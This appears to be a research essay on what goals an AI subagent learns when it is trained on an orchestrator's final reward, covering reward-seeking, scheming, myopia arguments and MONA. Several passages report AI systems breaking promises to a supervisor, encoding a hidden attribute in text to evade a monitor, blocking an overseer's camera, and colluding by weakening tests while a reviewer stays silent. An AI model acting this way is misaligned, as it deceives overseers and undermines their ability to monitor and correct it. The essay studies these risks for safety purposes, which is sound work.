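For the file-finder, a direct comparison would train two copies of one pretrained model, rewarding one for naming the right file and the other for the test result. The orchestrator would stay frozen so it couldn't adapt to either copy's reports. Both copies would get the same instructions, which wouldn't ask for warnings about dependent files. An untrained third copy would show how often the model gives such warnings anyway. If only the copy trained on the test result gave more warnings than the untrained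 copy, the final reward would be the likely cause.

If the warnings did not increase, the reason might be too little training. If warnings raise a pass rate of about 60% by 1.6 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the difference would equal its standard error only after about 1,900 attempts with each kind of report.

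## What goal does a subagent trained this way learn?

Suppose someone ran this comparison and the file-finder trained on the test result gave more warnings about dependent files. We still wouldn't know what goal it had learned, because several goals lead to the same report in nearly all training tasks and so earn the same reward.

### Six candidates

The simplest possibility is that the subagent learns a set of habits. The file-finder would search for the error message, open the most likely file and mention its dependents because those steps were correlated with high rewards in training. It wouldn't need to represent what the steps lead to.

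A second candidate is getting the orchestrator to accept the report. If the orchestrator checks reports carefully, most of the reports it accepts are correct, so this goal earns about as much reward as wanting the repair to succeed. If the orchestrator is easy to persuade, wanting the repair to succeed earns more of the final reward, because the tests fail more often after persuasive but wrong reports. The use-based gate in SELFCEST instead favours getting the report accepted, since it trains a clone only when the clone's answer reappears in the root's reasoning.

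The file-finder's goal might instead be for the whole task to succeed, meaning the program stops crashing. Or its goal might be to get the reward that all the actions in the task share, whether or not the program works. It could also be to get a high return for the single action it is taking, regardless of how training reinforces the others. Finally, its goal might extend beyond the task, such as keeping this program in good order for years.

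The table gives each candidate a case in which it leads to different behaviour from at least one rival.

| Goal | Case | What a file-finder with this goal does | What a rival goal leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of good subtask work | The orchestrator will delete the three dependent files after the repair | Warns about them anyway | Task success: leaves the warning out |
| Report accepted | The orchestrator is sure that the fault is in the network code and accepts contrary reports only half the time | Names the network code | Task success: names the date parser and gives evidence |
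| Success of the whole task | The tests miss the crash, and saying so would lead to a harder repair that passes them less often | Says so | Shared reward: keeps quiet |
| Reward on the shared episode | The developer truthfully offers a reward of 1 for the whole attempt in return for an empty report | Returns an empty report | Task success: keeps searching |
| Return on the single action | A tidy search on the second turn adds 0.3 to that turn's return alone, but lowers the pass rate from 60% to 50% | Searches tidily, for an expected return of 0.8 instead of 0.6 | Shared reward: searches in the way that gives a 60% pass rate |
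| An aim that outruns the task | A map of the code would help with tomorrow's repair, but makes today's tests slightly less likely to pass | Writes the map | Shared reward: skips the map |

These cases are idealized, and a real model could have a mixture of motives. Its goal might be for the tests to pass, but it might also have a habit of listing dependent files, and then it would sometimes give the useless warning.

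### Equal fitness and unequal priors

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, from December 2025, is a way to think about which of these motives training produces. It treats each motive as a cognitive pattern that competes for influence over the model's behaviour. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes in training lead to that same pattern having influence once the model is deployed. For the file-finder, the causal chain looks like this:

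search → report → repair → test result → reward → return on the action → influence in deployment → long-run results

The candidate goals are at different points along the chain, with habits near the start and reward and return much later. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research sorts the motives that fit training best into three families. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers want influence only because it helps them achieve a later goal. Kludges are collections of narrower motives from earlier in the chain that together produce fit behaviour.

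All three families behave about equally well in training, so we can't use fitness to predict which one training will produce. That depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which include everything else that makes a motive easier or harder for training to produce. For example, pretraining may already have made some motives common, or some may be simpler for a network to represent.

The model doesn't include a formula for how fitness and priors interact, but a small calculation can illustrate it. Suppose a subagent is initially nine times as likely to be driven by habits as by wanting the task to succeed. If both motives earn the same reward, training leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If wanting success earns slightly more, and each round of training multiplies its relative odds by 1.02, the odds become even after about 111 rounds. Gradient descent doesn't copy whole motives in this way, so the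 number of rounds means little. But a final reward can favour one motive over another only if the two lead to different results on some training tasks.

Mallen argues that a single goal has an advantage over a kludge because it applies in every context, so more of the training reinforces it. This argument seems stronger for a model that learns from thousands of different tasks than for a file-finder that only looks for faulty files. Training the file-finder may only require reinforcing a few search habits.

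Schemers also have a single goal, but they need an extra step of reasoning to work out that performing well serves it. If the answer during training is always to perform well, this step is unnecessary, and Mallen suggests that a schemer might gradually lose it and become a fitness-seeker. He also stresses that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. The selection model leaves out what an AI might conclude when it reflects on its own motives, and Mallen thinks fitness-seeking goals are unlikely to stay stable under such reflection.

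### Return on the action and reward on the episode

Two of the candidate goals, a high return on the current action and a high reward on the episode, are especially hard to tell apart. With a single final reward and no discount, every action has the same return, from the file-finder's first search to the orchestrator's last edit, so agents with either goal make the same choices. Mallen regards the two goals as equally fit if training involves nothing else.

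The goals still differ in which actions count as the file-finder's allies. Mallen describes an action's terminal allies as the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. If the file-finder wants reward on the episode, its terminal allies include the orchestrator's edits two hours later. If it wants the return on its current action, that action has no terminal ally other than itself, and the file-finder cooperates with later actions, including its own next turn, only because one score currently covers them all.

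Small changes to the training method can make the goals unequal. Many methods limit how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher return no longer brings more reinforcement. Mallen thinks that quirks like this can select for actions aimed at getting reinforced. Wu and colleagues' gate seems likely to have such an effect, because it protects reports judged helpful from negative advantages but doesn't protect the orchestrator's actions. The subagent therefore gains from having its report judged helpful even if the tests then fail.

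A developer could also separate the goals deliberately by adding a score for each action, as in Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Mallen thinks an agent that wants only the return on its current action might be safer, because a single action offers little room to plan a takeover. Once training had produced this goal, the developer could set the added scores to zero, and the agent would do ordinary work exactly as if it wanted reward on the episode.

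The goal of Mallen's third type is to be the system that does the work in deployment, whatever reward that brings. A file-finder of this type would refuse a reward of 1 for an empty report, because the developer would notice and retrain it. It would therefore look like a file-finder whose goal is to get the program repaired. Mallen warns that if developers train models not to accept such offers, they may end up with this type or with a schemer.

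### Does reward become a goal at all?

An objection from 2022 is that training an agent on a reward need not make the agent want that reward. Policy-gradient updates strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, such as the file-finder's search for the error message. The reward never appears in the file-finder's context, and the update rule doesn't require the file-finder to think about it.

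According to this objection, training selects for whatever always goes with high reward, such as naming the right file, as much as for high reward itself, so selection for high reward doesn't settle which goal the subagent learns. And an agent that had come to care about working programs would have a reason not to chase reward for its own sake, because if it did, further training might turn it into an agent that no longer cared about programs.

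One reply is that the objection was originally about networks that start from random weights, which have no concept of reward early in training. A pretrained language model has read about reinforcement learning, unit tests and graders, so it can think "the tests decide my score" on its first attempt. If the attempt succeeds, training reinforces that thought along with the search. Another reply is that a simple learning rule can produce a network that does its own planning, so the simplicity of the rule doesn't limit the network to habits.

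In 2026, OpenAI reported that during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how a scenario is rewarded, graded or overseen. But a model that writes about its grader may still act for other reasons.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the link to behaviour more directly. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although using it was the way to finish the task.

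A late checkpoint from an o3 training run without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. A fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would have produced no gap, so the late checkpoint's behaviour must have depended partly on what it believed about the grader.

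Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotes. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law, while their preferences among those other three changed much less. On ordinary agentic programming exercises, which are probably closest to the file-finder's work, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

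This makes reward on the episode a more serious candidate than the original objection suggests. But Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to get something else. Their tests also didn't involve subagents and can't distinguish the return on an action from the reward on an episode. So the file-finder could plausibly consult its beliefs about the tests in some situations and follow habits in most others.

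### How a goal can outrun its reward

The final reward depends only on what happens up to the tests, but it can reinforce a goal that extends beyond them. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins within each episode. The model might learn to want coins in the current episode, or coins over all time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely gets a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals earn the same reward.

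Carlsmith's main reason to expect the wider goal is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may still care whether someone solves it after the five minutes are up. Similarly, "find out why this program crashes" doesn't mention the end of the file-finder's fourth turn, and "make this program work" doesn't mention when the tests finish.

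It is also unclear how a model would represent such a limit. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from model time, which a model might measure in tokens or steps. The file-finder experiences four turns and never observes the two hours between its report and the tests. To have a goal that ends exactly at the tests, it would need some idea of an event it has never observed. A goal with no such limit, or a goal about the report itself, might be easier to learn.

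Goals of this last kind can stay within the episode even if they include no time limit. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what happens as a result. Similarly, a file-finder that wants its report to name the right file could search hard for the fault while having no preference about what the orchestrator does with the report.

The main argument against goals that extend past the episode is that training penalizes them whenever they reduce reward. Carlsmith's mathematics model would lose reward if it spent its five minutes on a letter urging later generations to solve the problem. The file-finder loses reward if it writes a map for tomorrow instead of checking its current answer. The strength of this penalty depends on how often the conflict comes up. Suppose it arises in one task out of 100, and writing the map lowers the pass rate on those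 tasks from about 60% to 55%. The difference would equal its standard error after about 190 such attempts with the map and 190 without, which would take about 38,000 attempts overall.

Developers can deliberately make such conflicts more common. Carlsmith suggests offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and training against the choice to wait. He expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now to avoid being modified, and so keep its goal.

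Training might also create a longer-term goal because that goal leads the model to perform well in training. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen easily, since gradient descent makes small changes and each has to improve the reward. Extending a file-finder's goal for a program from today to tomorrow wouldn't give it much reason to perform well in training as a means to that goal. But he doesn't rule it out, because small steps in a space with billions of dimensions can have results that are hard to anticipate.

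In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced models that understand their situation, have coherent goals, and are trained on varied real-world tasks with long horizons. He thought training on tasks with shorter horizons might reduce it. A final reward gives a subagent a longer horizon than a subtask reward would, so on this view it removes a possible safeguard.

### Whose reward counts as its own?

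If the file-finder does want reward, it could be an *on-episode* reward seeker, which wants only the reward that reinforces its current actions. Or it could be a *beyond-episode* reward seeker, which also cares about reward in other episodes, such as those of every instance that runs on the same weights, and might give up some reward in the current episode to get it. Some beyond-episode reward seekers would behave well in training so that training doesn't change their goal.

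A tentative estimate from 2026 puts the probability at 55% for on-episode reward seekers, 25% for beyond-episode reward seekers that guard their goal, and 20% for beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. These figures are someone's judgement about near-future models, not measurements. They compare only these three types, all of which seek reward, so they don't show how likely a file-finding subagent is to seek reward at all.

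The argument that a subagent learns to seek reward beyond its own episode starts with pretraining. People usually refer to an AI system by its name, as if all its instances were one individual, and developers try to give those instances a consistent character. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning already counting other instances' reward as its own. Developers may later keep models that protect their own goals, because those models pass more safety evaluations.

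Wanting only on-episode reward has other advantages over having a wider goal. An agent that wants only this doesn't waste effort thinking about other episodes, and it has no wider goal that could lead to serious mistakes, such as acting on that goal in the false belief that training is over. The two goals are also so similar that a small change to the weights might turn the wider goal into the narrower one before the model learns to protect the wider goal.

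Another argument for on-episode reward applies when several instances work on the same code. An agent that wants reward for all of them will help the others with their subtasks, even if it does worse on its own. The 2026 estimate assumes that developers will probably score each subtask separately, because this gives less noisy feedback. Helping then lowers the agent's own reward, so training discourages the wider goal. This assumption doesn't hold when subagents are trained on the orchestrator's final reward, because they then share one score.

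Suppose the file-finder can spend its last turn either checking its answer or sending useful information to a second subagent that is looking for a separate fault. If it checks its answer, it succeeds 80% of the time and the second subagent succeeds 50% of the time. If it sends the information, those rates are 70% and 80%. Suppose the two results are independent and the tests pass only if both subagents succeed.

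| Choice | File-finder's subtask reward | Sum of both subtask rewards | Final reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check its own answer | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Help the other subagent | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

With separate subtask rewards, an on-episode reward seeker checks its answer and gets 0.8. A beyond-episode reward seeker helps instead, because this raises the total reward from 1.3 to 1.5, but it gets only 0.7 itself, so training discourages helping. With a final reward, both types help, and training reinforces them equally. Training therefore no longer discourages the wider goal when the help stays within the task.

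The final reward doesn't create any pressure toward the wider goal. It makes the second subagent's actions part of the file-finder's own episode, so the file-finder no longer has to care about other episodes to help it. The two goals still differ when the file-finder can help an instance working on a separately scored task. The map for tomorrow's repair is an example, and training still discourages making it.

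The reversal should therefore make on-episode reward somewhat less likely than 55%, though there is no good basis for estimating how much. If the lost pressure had raised its odds against the alternatives by a factor of 1.5, removing that pressure would lower the figure to about 45%. The effect would be smaller if the training tasks gave models many other chances to trade reward between episodes.

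The goal a subagent learns also depends heavily on what it takes "I" to refer to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies five possibilities, including the weights, the single instance and the whole family of models. A file-finder that identifies with its instance and one that identifies with its weights would both aim for a high final reward on this task, so training within a single task wouldn't favour either self-concept.

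If the file-finder shares weights with the orchestrator, it may also have aims that the network learned in the orchestrator's role. Training as the orchestrator gives the network many chances to learn to care about the finished program, and that aim could carry over into the file-finder's four-turn run because the weights are the same. Small maze agents provide a distant analogy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained some agents to reach one coloured shape and then a different one. The agents often still valued features of the first goal during the second stage, even when those features no longer earned any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Passing the tests could be such a shared feature for an orchestrator and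 a file-finder that both train on the final reward. However, the two roles usually train together, while the maze agents learned their goals one after the other. A network can also learn to behave differently depending on which role its instructions describe.

### An experiment to separate the candidates

Someone could test these goals by extending the earlier comparison of subtask and final rewards. The test would need five versions of the file-finder, all trained from one pretrained model.

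| Version | Training before the test | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Goals and habits from pretraining |
| Subtask reward | As file-finder, on naming the right file | The effect of practice at the subtask |
| Final reward | As file-finder, on the test result, with a frozen orchestrator | The effect of the longer reward |
| Orchestrator only | As orchestrator, on the test result | Aims that carry over from the other role |
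| Both roles | As file-finder and orchestrator, on the test result | The effect of sharing weights |

During the test, every version would find files for the same frozen orchestrator. All versions would have the same file access and four turns each. The training tasks would contain none of the conflicts in the first table, since training on a conflict would teach the model an answer to it.

Each conflict would come in two versions that differ in one fact. For example, the instructions would say in half of the runs that the orchestrator will edit the three dependent files, and in the other half that it will delete them. A file-finder that warns equally often in both versions is probably following a habit. In the conflict over the map of the code, the developer would either keep using the program after the tests or delete it. If the file-finder writes the map much more often when the program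 will stay in use, it probably has a goal that extends beyond the task.

Testing beliefs about reward needs a different method, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and chose accordingly. The experiment could use their synthetic documents instead. One copy of each version would learn that the grader rewards passing tests while developers want the crash fixed, even if the tests then fail. Another copy would learn the reverse. A file-finder whose goal is reward should favor passing the tests in the first copy and fixing the crash in the second. One whose goal is to do what the developers intend should make the opposite choices, and one whose goal is a working program should fix the crash in both.

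The main measure would be how much behaviour changes between the two versions of a conflict, compared across the five versions of the file-finder. With 1,000 runs for each version of a conflict and rates near 50%, the standard error of this comparison is about 3 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points would be clear. The standard error covers only the variation between runs, and SELFCEST's training runs varied a lot, so each kind of training would also need to be repeated several times.

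A weaker version might fail to adjust because it hasn't understood the situation. After each run, the researchers could ask a fresh copy with the same information which choice would make the tests more likely to pass, and exclude the cases it gets wrong. They should also repeat the experiment at several points during training, since a subagent trained on a final reward could learn habits first and a goal only later.

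A second measure would check whether the choices fit together. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects. For the file-finder, the options could be outcomes such as an accepted report, a passed test or an easier repair tomorrow. Eight outcomes would give 28 pairs. If one set of scores predicted most of the file-finder's choices in unfamiliar programs, a common goal would be more plausible than a collection of separate habits.

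A file-finder that tries to keep training from changing its goal could still look like one that wants reward, because it would choose reward whenever it believed training might follow. This is less of a concern for a model with a few billion parameters than for a frontier model, for which the researchers would need evidence from inside the network as well as from its choices.

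## Can one still argue that short-running workers stay myopic?

Developers might argue that they needn't ask what the file-finder wants, because an instance that stops after four turns has no reason to care about a test suite that runs two hours later. The parts of this argument come from several writers, who were mostly thinking of AI systems built from many limited components.

### The argument and its sources

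*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that developers can get everything a general AI would offer from a collection of AI services, each with a limited task. Such services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler argues that a system optimized for tasks with a limited time horizon, however intelligent, need not have open-ended goals such as preserving itself or acquiring resources, because pursuing them would make it worse at its job.

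Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) goes from "need not" to the stronger "will not" when it summarizes Drexler's view. It describes each service as "relatively specialised and myopic", meaning that the service focuses on performance in the current episode and doesn't maximize anything over the whole future. Ngo revised the summary after Drexler commented on drafts, but warns that it may still misrepresent Drexler in places.

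In discussing whether several AI systems would collude to deceive their users, Drexler considers it natural to apply fixed instances without memory to one problem after another, and to give each instance only the information its problem requires.

*The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that builds tools for reasoning, argues that developers should supervise how a system works instead of its results. They would do this by splitting a long task into short subtasks that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate and judge each one. Ought hopes for systems with "each component optimized based on how well it accomplishes its local role". It also thinks that a component with little computing power and memory is less likely to hide extensive knowledge from its developers.

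Together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. The worker runs only briefly.
2. Training judges the worker on its own work.
3. The worker knows little about the wider task.
4. It keeps no memory after its run.
5. It can do little in the time it has.

Conclusion: the worker is indifferent to what happens after its run.

Drexler and Ought each defend only part of this list, and neither claims that it applies to a worker that shares an orchestrator's reward.

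### The premises under a final reward

A final reward makes one premise false by definition, because training scores the file-finder on the test results rather than on its own work.

Compare two file-finders that start from the same model, with the same instructions, four turns and no memory. One is scored on whether it names the right file, and the other on the test result. They have the same knowledge and abilities, yet training may push them towards different reports. So if the first one is short-sighted and the second isn't, the length of the run can't explain the difference. A brief run seemed to imply a short-sighted aim only because we assumed that the reward didn't depend on anything after the run.

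Ought anticipated that a developer could start with a sensible division of a task, measure the final result, and then train every component to improve it. It expects strong pressure to do this, because training the whole system together nearly always improves the chosen measure. It warns that the components then lose their separate meanings, and nobody can interpret them in isolation. One of its examples is WebGPT, a question-answering system that learns which search queries lead to highly rated final answers. A file-finder trained on the test result is similar, so Ought's case for local supervision doesn't apply to it.

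Drexler's account of what limits a service also depends on how the service is trained. He argues that a machine translation system, his main example, performs a bounded task because developers optimize it for that task, even though translation may require broad knowledge of history, science and human motives. He also warns that optimizing advice for the results it produces favours manipulating the client's decisions. Training on the final reward optimizes the file-finder's report to its client, the orchestrator, in the same way.

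The other premises may well remain true, but we can infer only limits on what a worker can do from them, not what it aims at. Acting for a later result requires some expectation of that result, but no later memory of it. People write wills for grandchildren they will never see grow up, for example. Without memory, the file-finder can't check whether an earlier plan worked or continue it, unless it left a note in the workspace. This makes long plans harder to carry out, whatever their purpose.

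Lack of knowledge has a similar effect, since the file-finder can prepare for the orchestrator's edits only if something in its context suggests them. But a pretrained model asked to locate a bug can guess that somebody will fix it and run the tests. Training on a final reward may also weaken this limit by reinforcing the orchestrator's explanations of its plan, if the tests pass more often when it gives them. Later subagents would then know more about the wider task.

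The number of turns limits how many actions the file-finder can take, but not how long their effects last. One turn is enough to delete a test or start a background process that keeps running after the file-finder stops. How much a worker can do in a short run therefore depends heavily on its permissions.

### When little knowledge and little time are enough

A defender of the argument could accept all this and reply that the worker's aim makes no difference in practice. The file-finder may aim to get the tests to pass, but if it has four turns, can't change any files and returns only a file name, it has few ways to act on that aim other than finding the right file.

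Mallen's essay for Redwood Research offers some support for this reply. He argues that an AI rewarded after building a single training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humans irreversibly before the reward arrives. He thinks takeover is a much more plausible strategy if the AI treats its entire deployment as one episode. However, his argument depends on how long the AI has until its reward, whereas the defender relies on the length of the worker's run. In the repair task, the time until the reward includes two hours in which the orchestrator can act on whatever the file-finder told it.

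The reply is strongest if the developer controls everything the worker leaves behind. If the file-finder has to pick one name from a list of 1,000 files, its report carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). A free-text report of 256 bytes, the limit that Li and colleagues use, can carry up to 2,048 bits, enough for arguments, false claims and instructions. If the orchestrator also checks the named file before editing it, a misleading choice will usually waste only a little time.

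The developer also has to consider all the workers together. Suppose one run in 10,000 gives a worker the knowledge and access to do something harmful that would raise the final reward. A task with 50 workers would include such a run only about 0.5% of the time, but a developer who runs 1,000 of these tasks a day should expect five such runs. The defender therefore needs a limit on the damage one worker can do, as well as evidence that opportunities are rare.

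Under these conditions the worker may be safe to use, but "contained" describes it better than "myopic". The difference matters when the developer changes the setup. If the same file-finder later gets 40 turns and permission to edit the tests, it may start to act on an aim it previously had no way to pursue, whereas a file-finder that was indifferent to the tests would have no such aim.

### MONA sets the boundary with the reward

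Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), instead limits which rewards can reinforce an action and lets the agent work for as many steps as the task needs. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an online post, traces the idea back to Ought and lists MONA as a newer name for the idea.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return, which includes later rewards. MONA leaves out all the later rewards and adds an approval score, so the action at step i has to maximize

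rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ

Here rᴵᵢ is the immediate reward, and rᴬᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or a model and may take a long time to make the estimate, but must not base it on what happened after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, as long as the overseer understands why the preparation should help.

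Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent has an incentive to control an event only if the event lies on a causal path from its action to a reward that counts in its objective. For a file-finder trained on the tests, one such path runs from its report through the orchestrator's edits to the test result. Under MONA, the only path runs from the report to the overseer's approval, so the file-finder no longer gains from influencing the edits, although it still gains from impressing the overseer. The proof concerns what the objective rewards, so it doesn't rule out the trained model having a longer-term goal of its own.

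### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They looked for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way that requires at least two coordinated steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. This score had a weight of 0.1 relative to the code score. Suppose varied tests and overly simple tests both get full marks from the judge, and the code passes 60% of the varied tests or 95% of the simple ones. Without a discount, the total reward in ordinary training is 0.7 for varied tests and 1.05 for simple ones, so training favours simple tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step gets a reward of 0.1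 either way, so training does not favour simple tests.

The results fit this reasoning. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and code that didn't solve the full problem. Models trained with MONA got lower measured rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

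The second setting resembles a subagent's report more closely. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

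Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For one Welsh applicant, whose loan the data marked for acceptance, the summary presented income and expenses favourably. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality to English, the summary stressed how little disposable income was left. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. MONA models reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect their decisions. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times.

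This comes closer to a direct comparison of local and final rewards than the experiments on context summaries do. The monitor gave the summary the same score in both conditions, but only ordinary training also reinforced the summary for the loan decision that followed. However, the summary and decision steps shared weights and trained together, so the summary writer wasn't a separate subagent.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues tests almost directly the argument that brief runs keep a worker myopic. They still optimized over only one step, but a frozen model now made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval for the summary. The summary writer again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that tone. One-step optimization was therefore enough for the writer to learn behaviour that was rewarded through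 another model's later decision. If this can also happen in less artificial tasks, freezing the orchestrator wouldn't make a subagent short-sighted as long as the final result still determined the subagent's reward.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. Agents optimized over many steps learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. With accurate approval, an agent optimized over one step pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

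Farquhar and colleagues published the code for the grid, so others can rerun that part. They could not share some details of how they trained the language models, which makes those results harder to replicate exactly.

### The cost of cutting off later rewards

MONA almost always gets less of the measured reward than ordinary training. In the first two settings this was no real loss, because the extra reward came from cheating. But MONA also fails to teach good actions when the overseer can't tell they are good. The Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught it that move. Likewise, if mentioning an obscure settings file would help the tests pass, but the judge doesn't understand why, MONA won't teach the file-finder to mention it.

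How much performance a developer gives up therefore depends on how good the approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would lead to an optimal policy, and that approval that accurately forecasts how an expert would continue gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

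MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step. If the file-finder's whole run counts as one step, it could mislead the overseer over four turns, and MONA would reinforce all four. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Judging after the result is known

A developer could try to avoid the loss in performance by letting the overseer wait before scoring an action. In an example from a 2020 objection, an agent sends an email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. Under ordinary training, the overseer can reward the reply instead, and the learning method passes the credit back to the email. The objection is that the overseer could just wait for the reply and then score the email alone. This would make the training more competitive, but only partly myopic and more open to manipulation.

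If a judge reads the test results before scoring the file-finder's report, the episode still extends to the tests, even though the training code looks myopic because it applies a single score to the report. A report that caused a false pass could then get a high score. Developers could easily set this up without noticing, because most training software finishes a whole attempt before it updates the weights, so the judge can read everything that happened.

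Farquhar and colleagues rank several kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest kind, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent without observing what the agent does next. A developer might also use a prediction market, but in the loan task traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, so the overseer would reward the trick without understanding it. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole attempt and uses the final reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

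### Many brief workers with one reward

Ngo accepted that many of the services in Drexler's proposal could be naturally bounded and myopic. One of his objections was that the overseer assigning them work might need very long episodes to carry out complex plans, and could use the services for its own goals. A final reward adds to this problem by training the workers for the same outcome as the overseer.

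Suppose training changes one worker at a time and keeps a change only if it makes the workers' combined output more likely to pass the tests. After many changes, the workers may jointly carry out something that looks like a three-hour plan, although each runs for minutes and none has the whole plan in its context. Actual training is noisier and changes many workers at once, so the chance of passing can also fall.

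The same process can produce joint misconduct. Suppose one subagent sometimes weakens a test, and another reviews all changes to the tests. The tests normally pass 60% of the time. If the reviewer reports the weakened test, the orchestrator restores it and the pass rate stays at 60%. If the reviewer keeps quiet, the pass rate rises to 90%. Weakening a test therefore adds an average of 3 percentage points if the reviewer keeps quiet 10% of the time, and 15 points if it keeps quiet half the time. Likewise, the reviewer's silence raises the average pass rate more if the first subagent weakens tests more often. The two habits can therefore reinforce each other without any messages between the subagents.

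Giving the reviewer its own reward would change this. Mallen expects a monitor that cares only about its own reward to report misbehaviour by another instance of the same model, at least while developers can recognize the misbehaviour when they check. Staying silent would risk a low score and gain the monitor nothing. A reviewer trained on the final reward, however, gains from staying silent whenever the weakened test helps the attempt pass.

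Drexler says that similarity among systems, including shared histories and objectives, makes collusion easier. A final reward gives workers a shared objective, and shared weights give them a common training history. Workers' large numbers, private information and lack of memory still make it harder for them to agree on a plan. But they may not need to agree on one during a task if training has already coordinated their behaviour.

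Such coordination doesn't always develop, even when it would increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues also trained two agents in a series of auctions, where each agent could afford to bid more than the other in exactly half the rounds. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through their opening bids, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Rewards rose sharply for a while, but the agents went back to competing. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that problems with the training setup were responsible. Each agent also had its own reward, so the result is weak evidence about agents that share one.

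METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated on shared projects, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviours involved. OpenAI also says that it lets models delegate work to other agents in a fraction of its training and evaluation samples. This evidence does not show whether the agents had trained on a shared reward, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has made their training reward public.

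### What a developer has to state

The file-finder trained on the file name and the one trained on the tests both stop after four turns, so run length alone doesn't show whether a subagent is myopic about events after its run. To support a claim that it is, a developer has to describe how reward reaches the subagent's tokens.

The description should name every score that enters the update and the latest event that can change each one. If a judge gives the score, the developer should say what the judge could read when scoring and whether it tried to predict the outcome of the whole task. A normalized score also depends on the other attempts in the group, so the developer should say whether the subagent could affect those attempts.

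The history of the weights also matters. A file-finder might now be scored only on its local task, but its weights may have been trained earlier on final rewards, perhaps in the orchestrator's role. The developer may also have picked its checkpoint by success on whole tasks.

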